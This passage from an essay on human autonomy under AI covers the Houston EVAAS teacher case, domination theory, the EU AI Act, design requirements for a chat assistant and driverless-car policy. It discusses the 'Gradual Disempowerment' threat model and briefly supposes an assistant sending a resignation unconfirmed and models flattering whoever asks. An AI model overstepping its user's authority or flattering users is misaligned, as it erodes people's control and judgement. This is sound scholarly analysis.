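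In 2012 the district made low scores grounds for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Nine teachers and their union sued in 2014, according to Education Week (2017).

SAS kept its code and equations secret from both the teachers and the district, and the district never audited the scores. Even the teachers' expert witness, who had far more access than any teacher, couldn't reproduce them. Unlike Loomis, the teachers also couldn't check all the data that went into their scores, because each score depended on the results of students across the state. The district wouldn't promptly correct mistakes either. It said it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change every other teacher's score.

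In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go forward. He compared them to two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test and couldn't have the samples retested because the samples no longer existed. The district argued that EVAAS was only one factor that a hearing officer might consider, but Smith found this unbelievable given the district's own policies. He added that SAS could keep its secrets, but the district could not base dismissals on them if that denied teachers a fair procedure.

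Smith rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. Their own expert had conceded that the scores were correlated with teachers' effects on test results, and the US Constitution allows governments to use blunt tools. The two sides settled before a final decision in the case. The district agreed to restrict its use of such scores, consult teachers about evaluations and pay $237,000 towards legal costs, according to the teachers' union AFT.

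EVAAS does badly on all four of Rubel and colleagues' factors. The stakes were high, and a teacher's score could drop because of errors in data entry or code that no teacher was responsible for. The burden was probably uneven too. Journalists who examined EVAAS scores in Ohio found that the average was two and a half times higher in districts with a median family income above $35,000 than in poorer districts.

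Like Loomis, the teachers lacked adequate information, but they also lacked agency. Even a teacher who discovered an error in her score could not get the district to correct it promptly.

### Unaccountable power and domination

If every EVAAS score had been correct, the district would have dismissed only weak teachers, but the good ones would still have depended on a number that nobody could check. Republican political theory, which is unrelated to the American party, explains why this matters. It defines freedom as the absence of domination. A person is dominated when someone else can interfere in her choices at will and with impunity, whether or not they ever do.

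Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, explains the idea with the example of a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave does as he likes only as long as the master allows it, and he has to keep the master's wishes in mind. To be free, he needs what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls "antipower", the means to hold the master to account. On this view, even a system accurate enough to meet Raz's test for authority would dominate people if they couldn't challenge it.

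Hamilton applies the argument mainly to advertising and social media. A man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browser so that advertisements won't spoil the surprise for his partner. He has changed his behaviour because of what the companies could do, and he has no way to hold them accountable. Hamilton also argues that companies can influence elections across borders, where national governments struggle to control them.

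The ring example shows how domination works, but the man can avoid most of the problem with one click. The argument is stronger for public decisions, since Marta can leave a social network much more easily than her city's jurisdiction. EVAAS can't dominate anyone because it has no will, but the district dominates its teachers if it can use the scores against them without having to justify those scores.

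Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose work Hamilton discusses, argue that rule by algorithm could reduce domination because software has no will of its own and leaves officials less discretion, and because hunger or a bad mood can't make its decisions harsher. But they accept that it could transmit its creators' will. If a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, its customers must be able to challenge the decisions.

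### Whether a human official is any less opaque

Defenders of algorithms can point out that nobody can inspect a judge's brain either. The Wisconsin court observed that decisions about treatment and supervision had often depended on a judge's intuition or a correctional officer's habits. A judge may dislike a defendant's manner and then give respectable reasons for a harsh sentence. Software is easier to examine in some ways. An auditor can change only the defendant's gender and see whether the score changes, which nobody can do with a judge.

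That is a good argument for open and audited software, but the owners of COMPAS and EVAAS kept them secret to protect their business. People have also developed ways to deal with the opacity of other people. Judges give reasons in public, and a higher court can reject them. Under Texas law, a teacher facing dismissal could cross-examine every witness against her, but not EVAAS. A biased judge also affects only the people who come before him, whereas a flaw in a widely used tool can affect defendants in every court that relies on it.

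The comparison therefore depends on the whole procedure around a decision. A published formula with a quick appeal may subject teachers to less domination than a head teacher who can dismiss them without giving reasons. A secret score is worse than a judge who must defend their reasoning on appeal, even if the score is somewhat more accurate.

### Gradual disempowerment

The Houston teachers had some power over the district because their union had more than 6,100 members, a human judge considered their evidence, and the district couldn't run its schools without teachers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen if institutions stopped needing people.

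Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to function. A state that needs taxpayers and skilled workers has a reason to educate its citizens, and one that needs soldiers has to consider that they may refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate the implicit influence that comes from being needed, because no society has ever been without it.

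AI could weaken political autonomy. If governments got most of their revenue from AI companies' profits, they would have less reason to look after citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that rely on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their people. Automated police would not refuse orders, and surveillance could stop protests before they began. If AI drafted and interpreted the laws, people might need AI to understand the rules they lived under. These changes would reinforce each other, since companies that grew rich by replacing workers could spend their money on influencing policy.

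Citizens could lose political influence even if every AI system obeyed its developers. Competition would be enough, because governments and companies that kept slower human staff would fall behind those that replaced them with AI. Elections might continue, much as British laws still need the king's assent although he no longer has any real say in them. Citizens would still form opinions and vote, but their votes would have less and less influence on what the state did. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could become irreversible and even lead to human extinction.

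The main objection is that people would notice and fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out organised resistance. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, if people expected to lose power to AI, they could cause a political upheaval long before AI could run a state. The history of the British monarchy supports him, since kings lost their power through open conflict, such as Parliament's war against Charles I, which led to his execution.

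*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly raises the possibility that people could deal with the problems as they emerge. It adds that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI really served human interests, since human decision-makers are often selfish and incompetent.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the argument about resistance. They reply that people would need the state to protect their economic power, and economic power to influence the state, while AI was weakening both. Jedlička makes a smooth, unopposed decline look unlikely but doesn't show that resistance would succeed. He concludes only that more futures are possible than the scenario allows. The Houston teachers resisted and won concessions, but they did so while the district still needed them. If Kulveit and colleagues are even partly right, people will find it easier to secure legal protections now, while institutions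 still depend on them, than later.

A republican would also deny that good intentions make it safe to hand power to AI. If AI governed citizens well but they could never take their power back, they would be like the slave with the kind master.

### What EU law offers

Two articles of the EU's AI Act address decisions like those Loomis and the teachers faced. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against trusting it automatically, override its output and stop it.

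Under Article 86, a person affected by certain decisions that rely on a high-risk system has the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation that made the decision must provide it if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk categories include some tools for evaluating employees and for assessing the risk of reoffending, so European versions of EVAAS and COMPAS would probably fall under both articles.

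The obligations for high-risk systems, including Article 14, do not apply yet. The 2026 *Digital Omnibus on AI* postponed them, and the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out the new dates:

- Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.
- Systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates have until 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

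Whether Article 86 applies yet is less clear. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and it belongs to the Act's chapter on enforcement and remedies, not the one on high-risk systems. If the postponement covers only the high-risk chapter, the right to an explanation formally applies already. But the high-risk chapter also contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so an authority could argue that until those rules apply, no system is high-risk and nobody has a right to an explanation.

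Even in full force, the two articles would meet only part of the republican demand. Article 14 gives the people who operate a system the power to override it, but they may have little reason to do so. Houston's district evaluated its principals partly on whether enough low-scoring teachers were removed, so a principal who defended one risked a worse evaluation. Article 86 gives the affected person a right only to an explanation. A Houston teacher could have learned that her score was the main reason for her dismissal, which she might already have known from the district's letter. She still could not have checked the score or made the district correct it.

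## Writing design requirements for each kind of autonomy

Under EU law, the company that builds a chat assistant decides most of how it should treat Marta. According to policy documents, the company should respect human autonomy, but a tester couldn't tell from that phrase alone whether the assistant passed. Someone has to turn the phrase into design requirements, which are concrete conditions that a system either meets or doesn't.

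### From a value to a requirement

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, calls this work value specification. In his chapter of the white paper by van de Poel and colleagues, he describes it as part of a longer process called Design for Values. Designers first identify whom a product may affect and which values are at stake. Next they define each value, which depends little on the product's setting. They then specify the value for that setting by translating it into norms, and the norms into design requirements.

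Van de Poel has illustrated the method with hen houses. One norm under the value of animal welfare is that hens should have enough room to live in, and a requirement under that norm sets a minimum floor area for each hen. An inspector can check this requirement by measuring the floor, although she can't measure welfare directly.

Each level exists for the sake of the one above it. Floor area matters only because hens need room, and room matters only because of their welfare. Designers can therefore check any requirement by asking what it is for. For example, a developer might want the assistant to remind users every ten minutes that they are in control. The people who wrote with slanted writing assistants already felt in control while the software determined which ideas they saw. The reminder would strengthen that feeling without giving users any more control.

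Working downwards takes more judgement, because a value doesn't logically imply any particular requirement. A henhouse could meet a requirement for floor space and still give the hens nowhere to nest. After listing the requirements, a designer should try to imagine a system that meets all of them but still violates the norm, and add more requirements if that is easy to do.

### Who is affected, and who has the duty

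Designers can find out whom a system affects by using a tool from *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022). The tool adapts the assurance case, a structured argument that engineers use to show that something like an aircraft is acceptably safe. An assurance case breaks one large claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence, so that a critic can see where the argument is weak. Designers use the adapted version, called PRAISE, to argue that the use of a system is ethically acceptable, not only safe. Under PRAISE, the use of a system is acceptable if nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it, which is close to Rubel and colleagues' test of reasonable endorsement.

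One branch of the argument is about autonomy. Developers list the "autonomy risk-bearers", meaning the groups whose autonomy the system might limit, and support five claims about each group:

- The system does not unduly nudge or coerce them.
- It does not deceive or misinform them.
- It responds to considerations that they would endorse.
- They can give informed consent or opt out.
- They can stop or avoid the system if it goes wrong.

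Porter and colleagues use an imaginary robotaxi service as their running example. Its autonomy risk-bearers include passengers, pedestrians, local residents and human taxi drivers. The claim about considerations is the least familiar of the five. For example, a passenger travelling alone at night might not want the taxi to pick up a drunken stag party, even if the extra stop would be efficient.

The developers record their findings in a "human autonomy matrix". For the assistant, it might begin like this:

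| Who | How the assistant could limit their autonomy | Can they opt out? |
|---|---|---|
| Marta | It could steer or misinform her, or send a letter before she can stop it. | Yes |
| Her friend | It could condemn him on her account alone, which he would reject as one-sided. | No |
| The tenant facing eviction | It could help Marta leave without raising the case, so that the tenant loses the help she needs to defend her home. | No |
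| Other voters and drivers | It could tilt the vote on a charge that binds them too. | No |

Porter and colleagues would probably leave out the last row, because they limit autonomy risk-bearers to people in a system's immediate vicinity and perhaps the workers who help to produce it. This makes sense for a taxi, but a chat assistant has no physical vicinity, and for political autonomy the list should include everyone the decision will bind. They also leave open what makes a constraint "undue", so developers can use the matrix to see where problems might arise but not to judge how much constraint is too much.

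Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that an AI system can't literally respect or disrespect anyone, because it isn't a moral agent and has no duties. It can still fall short of how it ought to be, just as a clock does when it doesn't keep time. The duty to make the clock keep time belongs to people, such as the clockmaker and whoever winds it. Norms for AI systems are therefore "ought-to-be" norms, and each one corresponds to "ought-to-do" norms for the people responsible.

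A design requirement is incomplete if nobody can identify who has a duty to meet it. "The assistant shall respect Marta's autonomy" doesn't specify anyone's duties. A more specific requirement is that the assistant ought to be free of hidden instructions to favour one side in a referendum. The developer then has a duty to check how it trained and instructed the assistant, and any business that builds a product on the assistant has a duty not to add such instructions. A regulator may also have a duty to look for them.

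### Three branches for the assistant

Marta's three questions need different norms because she has a different kind of authority in each. Udo Pesch suggests asking what range of activities a setting covers and how much authority people have to decide within it. Marta has the final say over whether to leave her job. She also decides whether to report her friend, but she has no authority over the facts, and the tenants have a claim that doesn't depend on what she wants. In the referendum she has one vote among many.

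The requirements in this table illustrate the method. No developer has adopted them as standards, and a real specification would need many more.

| Value | Norm | Design requirement (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal autonomy | The assistant ought to help a user decide by her own values. | When a user asks whether to make a major change in her life, the assistant finds out what matters most to her before it recommends anything, and any recommendation follows her priorities. |
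| Moral autonomy | The assistant ought to give a user reasons she can judge for herself, and ought not to favour her because she is the one asking. | When a user asks whether an act would be wrong, the assistant sets out what is at stake for each person before it gives any verdict, and the verdict is the same whichever party to the dispute is asking. |
| Political autonomy | The assistant ought to give all voters an equally fair basis for their judgement, and ought not to cost anyone a vote. | When a user asks about a ballot question, the summary contains the main arguments of both campaigns, whatever the assistant knows about her politics. Each campaign comes first in about half of all summaries, and every date matches the election office's. |

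A tester checks the personal requirement by sending the job question twice, with the same facts about pay, hours and distance. In one version, Marta says staying in her partner's city matters most to her. In the other, she says she wants better-paid work and is happy to move. The assistant fails if it recommends the same choice both times. It also fails if Marta mentions no priorities and the assistant tells her what to do without asking about them. A developer can justify this requirement by the norm above it, because advice that ignores a user's values has to rest on someone else's.

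Before writing a requirement for moral autonomy, the designer has to choose between two ideas of it. The requirement in the table follows the looser view, on which Marta may take advice as long as she thinks for herself. A strict Kantian might want the assistant to withhold its verdict. To test the requirement, the tester sends the assistant two descriptions of the overtime dispute with the same facts, one written as if by Marta and the other as if by her friend. The assistant fails if it tells Marta that reporting her friend is right and tells the friend that she would be betraying him. Many assistants might well fail, given how often the models in Cheng and colleagues' study sided with whoever was asking.

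Meeting the requirement would not show that Marta had understood anything. In Landes and colleagues' experiments, a recommendation with good reasons influenced people no more than one without reasons. The requirement gives Marta the opportunity to weigh the reasons, but no requirement on the assistant can make her do so.

To test the political requirement, the tester lists the arguments in the two campaigns' own leaflets, then asks the assistant about the congestion charge from two accounts, one whose history suggests a member of a motorists' association and one whose history suggests a cycling campaigner. The assistant fails if either summary omits a listed argument or if it gives a wrong registration deadline. Giving everyone an identical summary would not be enough, because the order of the arguments could sway voters across the city in the same direction. The rule about order exists for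 this reason. A tester can check it only over many conversations, whereas two are enough to catch a failure of the personal requirement.

The branches differ so much because tailoring advice to the user's priorities makes job advice better but referendum advice worse. If a developer applied the personal rule everywhere and Marta mentioned that money was tight, the assistant would advise her to vote against the charge. It would also give every other voter the arguments that suited what they already wanted. Marta may ask which side fits her views, and an accurate answer could help her, but the assistant should not tailor its advice to her views unless she asks. On the overtime question, the personal rule would let her affection for her friend decide what happens to the tenants' money.

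The political rule also works poorly outside political questions. If Marta asked about her job and received the same balanced summary of the case for and against resigning that every other user gets, she would learn almost nothing about her own decision.

### Roles, warnings and pauses

Engineers need more than a norm to know what to build. Buijsman and colleagues offer three design patterns that can give them ideas: role specification, defeater mechanisms and support for reflection. They developed the patterns mainly for professionals, such as doctors, who use AI to make decisions. Some of the patterns fit one kind of autonomy much better than another.

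Role specification means deciding which part of a task the person does and which part the system does. Buijsman and colleagues advise against giving both the same task and leaving the person to correct the system's work, because people find it hard to stay alert for rare errors and get little practice. In one study, consultants' problem-solving was 23% worse when a language model wrote the first draft of a report than when the consultants did the writing. Drivers of self-driving cars react more slowly the more they trust the system. Researchers found no such slowing when the person drove and the system only gave hints through the pedal and the steering wheel.

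In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system read the scans independently, and the patient went for further tests if either flagged a possible cancer. This was more sensitive than the usual reading by two radiologists, took much less work, and let the radiologist keep practising her skill.

The assistant could divide the overtime question similarly by inviting Marta to write down her own judgement before it gives one, so that she would have two answers to compare instead of one to approve. For the referendum, it could find the facts and their sources and let her weigh them. The evidence for role specification comes from work in which some answers are plainly better than others, so it supports the claim that people perform better in such roles, but it only indirectly supports the claim that they govern themselves better.

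When a person and a system have to share a task, Buijsman and colleagues recommend that the person regularly practice without the system, as pilots already must. A hospital can reasonably require this of its doctors. But a developer that made Marta plan her life unaided every few months would be treating her as if she were still training to run her own life.

A *defeater* is information that gives a user reason to doubt an output. Some defeaters, such as a warning that a case is very unlike the system's training data, cast doubt on the system's reliability. Others support a different conclusion. For example, American doctors use a system called NarxCare to predict from a patient's record of medicine purchases whether a request for opioids is a sign of addiction. The record can include painkillers for a pet, which the system doesn't distinguish from the patient's own. A second program that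 flagged prescriptions from vets would give the doctor a reason to disregard the prediction.

Buijsman and colleagues turn to defeaters because, in experiments so far, explanations of an AI system's output have not made users better at rejecting wrong answers or accepting right ones. They acknowledge that defeaters have not yet been tested much.

In earlier experiments, warnings didn't protect people from slanted writing assistants, and a record of absurd advice didn't make a chatbot less persuasive. A general notice such as "this assistant can make mistakes" is therefore unlikely to protect Marta's moral or political judgement, but a specific defeater might do more. The assistant could point out that it has only her side of the overtime dispute, or that its figures predate the city's change to the exemptions last week. A requirement could be that the assistant names any missing fact its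 answer depends on. A tester can check this by leaving out such a fact and seeing whether the assistant names it.

Systems often support reflection through "positive friction", a deliberate pause or extra step that makes people think about what they are doing. Before drafting Marta's resignation letter, the assistant might ask what would have to change for her to stay. The aim is to make her aware of any shift in her values, so that she can accept or reject it. Buijsman and colleagues say that this approach needs more empirical work. Even if a pause helps with resignations, it could be harmful elsewhere. If Marta is registering to vote an hour before the deadline, every "are you sure?" makes her more likely to miss it.

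Buijsman and colleagues also want systems to adapt to each user's values, rather than users adapting to the system. This is a good idea for the job question, and the personal requirement in the table depends on it. In a referendum, though, it would produce the tailored summaries that the political requirement forbids. A developer who adopted it as a general policy on autonomy would therefore protect personal autonomy at the expense of political autonomy.

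### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

Two of the largest developers have published documents on how their models should behave, and both discuss autonomy. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

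*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which OpenAI applies this to personal decisions. If a user might regret sending an angry email, the model may say so and help her reflect. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines her agency, and it must not treat its prediction of her decision as a decision she has already made. In Marta's case, the assistant may ask how her partner would feel about a move, but it may not turn down the job offer on her behalf because it expects her to regret accepting.

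OpenAI protects political autonomy in two ways. By default, the model should approach questions objectively. Users and developers can ask it to take a side, but it should not do so just because it thinks they would like to hear it. This is almost the same as the table's rule that a summary must not depend on the voter's politics. More firmly, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rules out using the models for manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy, or eroding participation in civic processes". Mowshowitz found the red-line principles unchanged in the new version.

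The default is weaker than it looks, though, because it can be changed. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change. Marta knows what she is getting if she asks for the case against the charge herself, but she may not know if the request comes from a company that builds its product on GPT. The red line against manipulation might cover a hidden instruction of this kind, but a designer who cared about political autonomy would add an explicit requirement that the company tell her.

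On moral autonomy, OpenAI mostly describes restraint. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which discusses an earlier version, the company already wanted users to make their own best decisions without a model steering them. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it says it does not want to adjudicate morality through its models. An assistant could follow both and still give Marta and her friend opposite answers, because it could flatter each of them without adjudicating anything.

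Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Under it, Claude should offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. The constitution allows reliance that a user would endorse on reflection, since someone who asks for a piece of code may not want a programming lesson. It also directs Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives.

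Anthropic also gives a political reason for these rules, the argument from concentrated influence. It therefore wants Claude to behave rather like a mediator or civil servant on contested moral and political questions, serving people on all sides and not usually volunteering an opinion. It also wants Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, because AI could replace the people whose cooperation such attempts have always needed. Kulveit and colleagues share this worry.

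Both companies therefore cover personal autonomy explicitly and political autonomy in part. Anthropic goes further on moral autonomy, because it wants users to reach their own conclusions by their own reasoning, but it mostly treats moral views as one kind of belief among others. Anthropic emphasizes how people form their choices, while OpenAI's phrase "understand, choose and act" also includes carrying them out, which makes it easier to derive a requirement about correct registration deadlines, for example. Both companies' documents are about how a model behaves, so only the city can give Marta an appeal against her exemption score.

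Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Rules are easier to test, but a model with good character might cope better with unforeseen cases. The difference matters less to a tester on autonomy, where both companies' texts mainly contain norms. Testers most need requirements for hard cases, but Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in those cases.

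Publishing norms at least lets outsiders test whether models follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) turned more than 100 statements from developers' specifications into tests for 16 models. It found compliance gaps of up to 20%, even with the developers' own models as judges. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

### Consent, overrides and the wrong kind

In PRAISE, consent supports only one of the five claims, though developers often treat it as settling every question about autonomy. If Marta agrees to the assistant's terms, her agreement can make it acceptable for the company to store her conversations. But it doesn't correct a wrong registration deadline, and she can't meaningfully agree to a slant she doesn't know about. Her friend, the tenant and the other drivers never see the terms. Porter and colleagues suggest that trustworthy regulators could consent for people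 who can't practically be asked. That may work for pedestrians near a robotaxi, but it is much less attractive for political opinions, because a government that consented on voters' behalf to an assistant's influence over them would have an interest in the result.

A developer writing a consent requirement should therefore state what the consent is for and who must give it. If some of those people have no chance to refuse, the developer needs a different requirement, such as the requirement to give both sides of a dispute the same verdict.

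Failures of overrides are harder to notice, because the button exists and works. According to Porter and colleagues, people need enough time, the relevant knowledge and skill, and controls they can reach in order to use an override. Suppose the assistant has access to Marta's email, sends her resignation at two in the morning and gives her thirty seconds to undo it. The developer has provided an override, but Marta can't use it because she is asleep. A better requirement is that the assistant sends no message ending a job, a tenancy or a contract until the user has seen the final text and confirmed it. A tester can check this by asking the assistant to "sort out" a resignation and then doing nothing.

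Porter and colleagues want the system to stop safely by itself when nobody could react in time. They add that a robotaxi in trouble should perhaps stop before it hands control to its passengers. Otherwise the passengers may get the blame for a crash they had no real chance to prevent.

An override also has to be safe for the person who uses it. Doctors may prescribe more opioids than NarxCare advises, but the system then labels them as overprescribers, and they risk losing their licence and even prosecution. Buijsman and colleagues point out that this harm comes from the role institutions have given the software's advice, rather than from the advice itself. Houston's principals were in a similar position when the district judged them partly on whether they removed low-scoring teachers. Both cases would meet a requirement that "a human can overrule the system". To protect anyone's judgement,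 the requirement would also have to prevent an override from counting, by itself, against the person who makes it.

The hardest failure to spot is a good requirement that protects the wrong kind of autonomy. Suppose Marta's city responds to complaints about the exemption software by adding a chat assistant to explain its decisions. The supplier tests the assistant thoroughly and confirms that it doesn't flatter applicants or press them to give up, asks what matters to them, and explains a score of 41 in plain language. These requirements all protect personal autonomy, but Marta still can't find out whether the city recorded her visits to disabled tenants correctly.

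Tracing the requirements back to the value they serve would have revealed the mistake. They are meant to protect Marta's control over her own choices, but the city decides whether to grant the exemption, and she has no way to hold it to its own rule. A better requirement might be that, before having to pay the charge, every applicant can see each fact behind her score, correct any that are wrong, and get a new decision from an official with the power to change the result. An auditor could test this by submitting a made-up application, having the city record one fact wrongly, and timing how long the correction takes.

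## Resolving conflicts between requirements

Two requirements can each protect someone's autonomy and still be impossible to meet together. Suppose Marta's city is writing rules for automated cars. Marta likes driving, and she gives cyclists more room than the law requires. One of the tenants she visits is blind and has never been able to drive. If the city requires a human driver in every car, Marta keeps her control, but the tenant still depends on other people for lifts. If it allows only cars without a steering wheel, he can travel alone, but she can no longer drive.

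### Three kinds of autonomy on the road

Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, examine this conflict in detail. Engineers usually rank cars on a scale from no automation to full automation, and treat human autonomy as whatever the machine leaves for the driver to do. Santoni de Sio and Fossa start from the other end. They ask which aspects of autonomy matter on the road, and then which form of automation would serve each. They find three aspects in a report that 14 experts wrote for the European Commission in 2020:

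- *Control over driving decisions* concerns how a car gets to its destination, such as when it overtakes and how fast it goes. This is mostly moral autonomy, because the room a driver leaves for a cyclist reflects her judgement of what she owes other people. The fit is loose, since people also express themselves through driving, and a taste for brisk acceleration belongs to personal autonomy.
- *Freedom to pursue a good life through mobility* concerns where a person goes and why. This is close to personal autonomy, although someone who can't get to a council meeting or a polling station loses some political autonomy too.
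- *A say in transport policy* is political autonomy, but in a wide sense. Santoni de Sio and Fossa want car companies, as well as governments, to answer to the people their products affect.

Keeping drivers in control is a reason to prefer partial automation, in which the driver and the system share the driving. A driver can't make a moral decision herself if she is unable to override a speed limiter in an emergency, or if the manufacturer has already decided how much room the car gives pedestrians.

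Mobility favours full automation over shared control. A person whose disability prevents her from driving usually can't supervise a car either, so shared control doesn't help her. Passengers also can't read or sleep if they have to watch the road. But mobility can also count against full automation, because for some people driving is itself part of a good life.

Fully driverless taxis are already available to anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, and have been since 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). At a public hearing, Claire Stanley of the American Council of the Blind said of her first ride in one, "I was in a vehicle all by myself. I had autonomy." *Robotaxis could be revolutionary for blind people* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) quotes her and another guide-dog owner, who said that about half of her Uber and Lyft drivers refuse to take her.

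Heydarian, Whistler and Silverman (2026), in *Navigating Toward AI*, surveyed 1,735 American adults and found the same divide between drivers and non-drivers. Developing driverless cars was "extremely important" to 37% of people who didn't drive but only 11% of those who did. The survey was designed to include many disabled people, so its results don't represent Americans in general.

It does show that removing the driver isn't enough. Only 9 of the 159 participants with physical disabilities had ever ridden in a driverless car, probably because many of them couldn't get a wheelchair into one. Of the 35 blind and low-vision people who had ridden in one, about half found the ride fully accessible. Some couldn't find the car when it arrived, and others ended up far from where they wanted to go.

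### What the four strategies would yield

*Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) describes four main ways designers can deal with conflicting values: optimising, satisficing, respecifying and innovating.

To *optimise*, they put the values on a common scale and choose the design with the best total. Suppose the city scores partial automation at 8 out of 10 for control and 3 for mobility, and full automation at 2 for control and 9 for mobility. These scores are invented, but they show how much depends on the weights:

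| Weight on control and on mobility | Partial automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| 50% and 50% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 40% and 60% | 5.0 | 6.2 |

The calculation gives a clear answer only because someone has already decided how much Marta's control matters compared with her tenant's mobility, which was the original dispute. If the city also averages over residents, a small loss to many drivers can outweigh a large gain to the few people who can't drive.

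To *satisfice*, designers set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets them all. The city might require that passengers can change the route and make the car stop safely, and that a person who can't drive can complete a journey alone. A driverless taxi could meet these minimums, but if the city instead required that an occupant can always take the wheel, no taxi without a wheel could qualify and the conflict would return. The strategy works only if the minimum for control is modest, and a keen driver may not find that adequate.

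Designers *respecify* a value by looking for another acceptable interpretation of it. Morally, Marta cares less about holding the wheel than about being able to act on her judgement about cyclists. A driverless car could let her set how much room it gives them, and her tenant could have the same setting. Santoni de Sio and Fossa doubt that choosing preferences in advance gives people enough control, since so much of driving is responding to what happens. A setting for cyclists does seem a poor substitute for that. But it would give moral control to people who have never had any on the road, and the city could restrict it so that passengers can give cyclists more room than the law requires, but not less.

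To *innovate*, designers find a new option that avoids the conflict. The obvious candidate is a car that can drive the whole journey itself but also has a steering wheel for people who can drive and want to. Marta would choose a mode before setting off, so the car would never have to hand over to her when she wasn't paying attention. This would remove most of the conflict between her and her tenant, though it would have drawbacks. If the city wanted full automation for safety, pedestrians would still bear the risk of Marta's driving. A wheelchair user would also need a ramp, whether or not the car had a steering wheel.

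Innovation can also mean improving public transport. In Heydarian and colleagues' survey, 98% of participants thought good public transport was at least somewhat important, while 47% thought the same of developing driverless cars. A bus that stops near the tenant's home and announces its stops might help him more than a taxi he can't often afford.

For this conflict, the city would do best to respecify control first and then set minimums, because neither step requires weighing one person's moral judgement against another's freedom to travel. Optimising suits the remaining questions, such as how many taxis to license, where the gains and losses are easier to compare.

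### Who decides

All four strategies require someone to choose the weights, the minimums or the acceptable interpretations. The third aspect of autonomy, a say in transport policy, concerns who makes these choices, so it is more than another item to score alongside the other two.

Santoni de Sio and Fossa illustrate this with the familiar puzzle of a driverless car that can't avoid a crash and must hit one group of people or another. Some ethicists would let the car's user choose in advance, to protect her moral autonomy. But if most users chose to protect themselves, cyclists and elderly pedestrians might bear the harm without any influence over those choices. Santoni de Sio and Fossa suggest that a parliament or government that represents everyone should have final authority. This seems right for any setting that moves risk from one person to another, but it gives no reason for a parliament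 to decide whether Marta takes the scenic route.

A dispute in Washington, DC shows how hard the public decision can be. Many blind residents wanted driverless taxis as soon as possible. Some wheelchair users wanted the city to keep the vehicles out until they were accessible, because ordinary taxis had become harder for them to use after Uber and Lyft arrived without any duty to carry wheelchairs. Both groups wanted to travel independently. Van de Poel distinguishes conflicts between stakeholders, such as this one, from conflicts between values. One type he identifies is disagreement about how to specify a value. The original bill required an accessible app but did not contain the word "wheelchair".

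He describes several ways to handle such a conflict. Designers can include the features that most people want and avoid those that some strongly oppose. In Washington that would have meant keeping out taxis without ramps, so the blind residents would have had to wait. The groups can also negotiate, though the result may favour whoever has the most power. Or they can look for requirements that each group can accept for its own reasons.

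The revised bill came close to the last of these, satisficing, because it set minimums for competing requirements. It limited each company to 200 vehicles, set a deadline for wheelchair access and gave rideshare drivers the right to bargain collectively, according to *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026). The committee still voted the bill down on 12 November (Bash, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*, 2026). Council members and activists were also arguing about jobs and public safety, according to *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026).

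More than 80 people and organisations had testified at a ten-hour hearing, so residents at least had a chance to influence the decision. The blind residents who spoke there exercised their political autonomy, but they were no more able to travel afterwards. A fair procedure can settle which requirement takes priority, but it doesn't make up for what the losing side lacks.

Companies also make some of these decisions. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars entered construction zones. Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market. The pause may well have been prudent, but passengers in Texas lost an option, and neither they nor their representatives had a say in the decision.

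### Whether more capable machines leave people less autonomous

The driving case may suggest that users always lose whatever autonomy their machines gain. Floridi and Cowls warn that "the growth in artificial autonomy may undermine the flourishing of human autonomy", and some engineers have written of transferring autonomy from people to machines.

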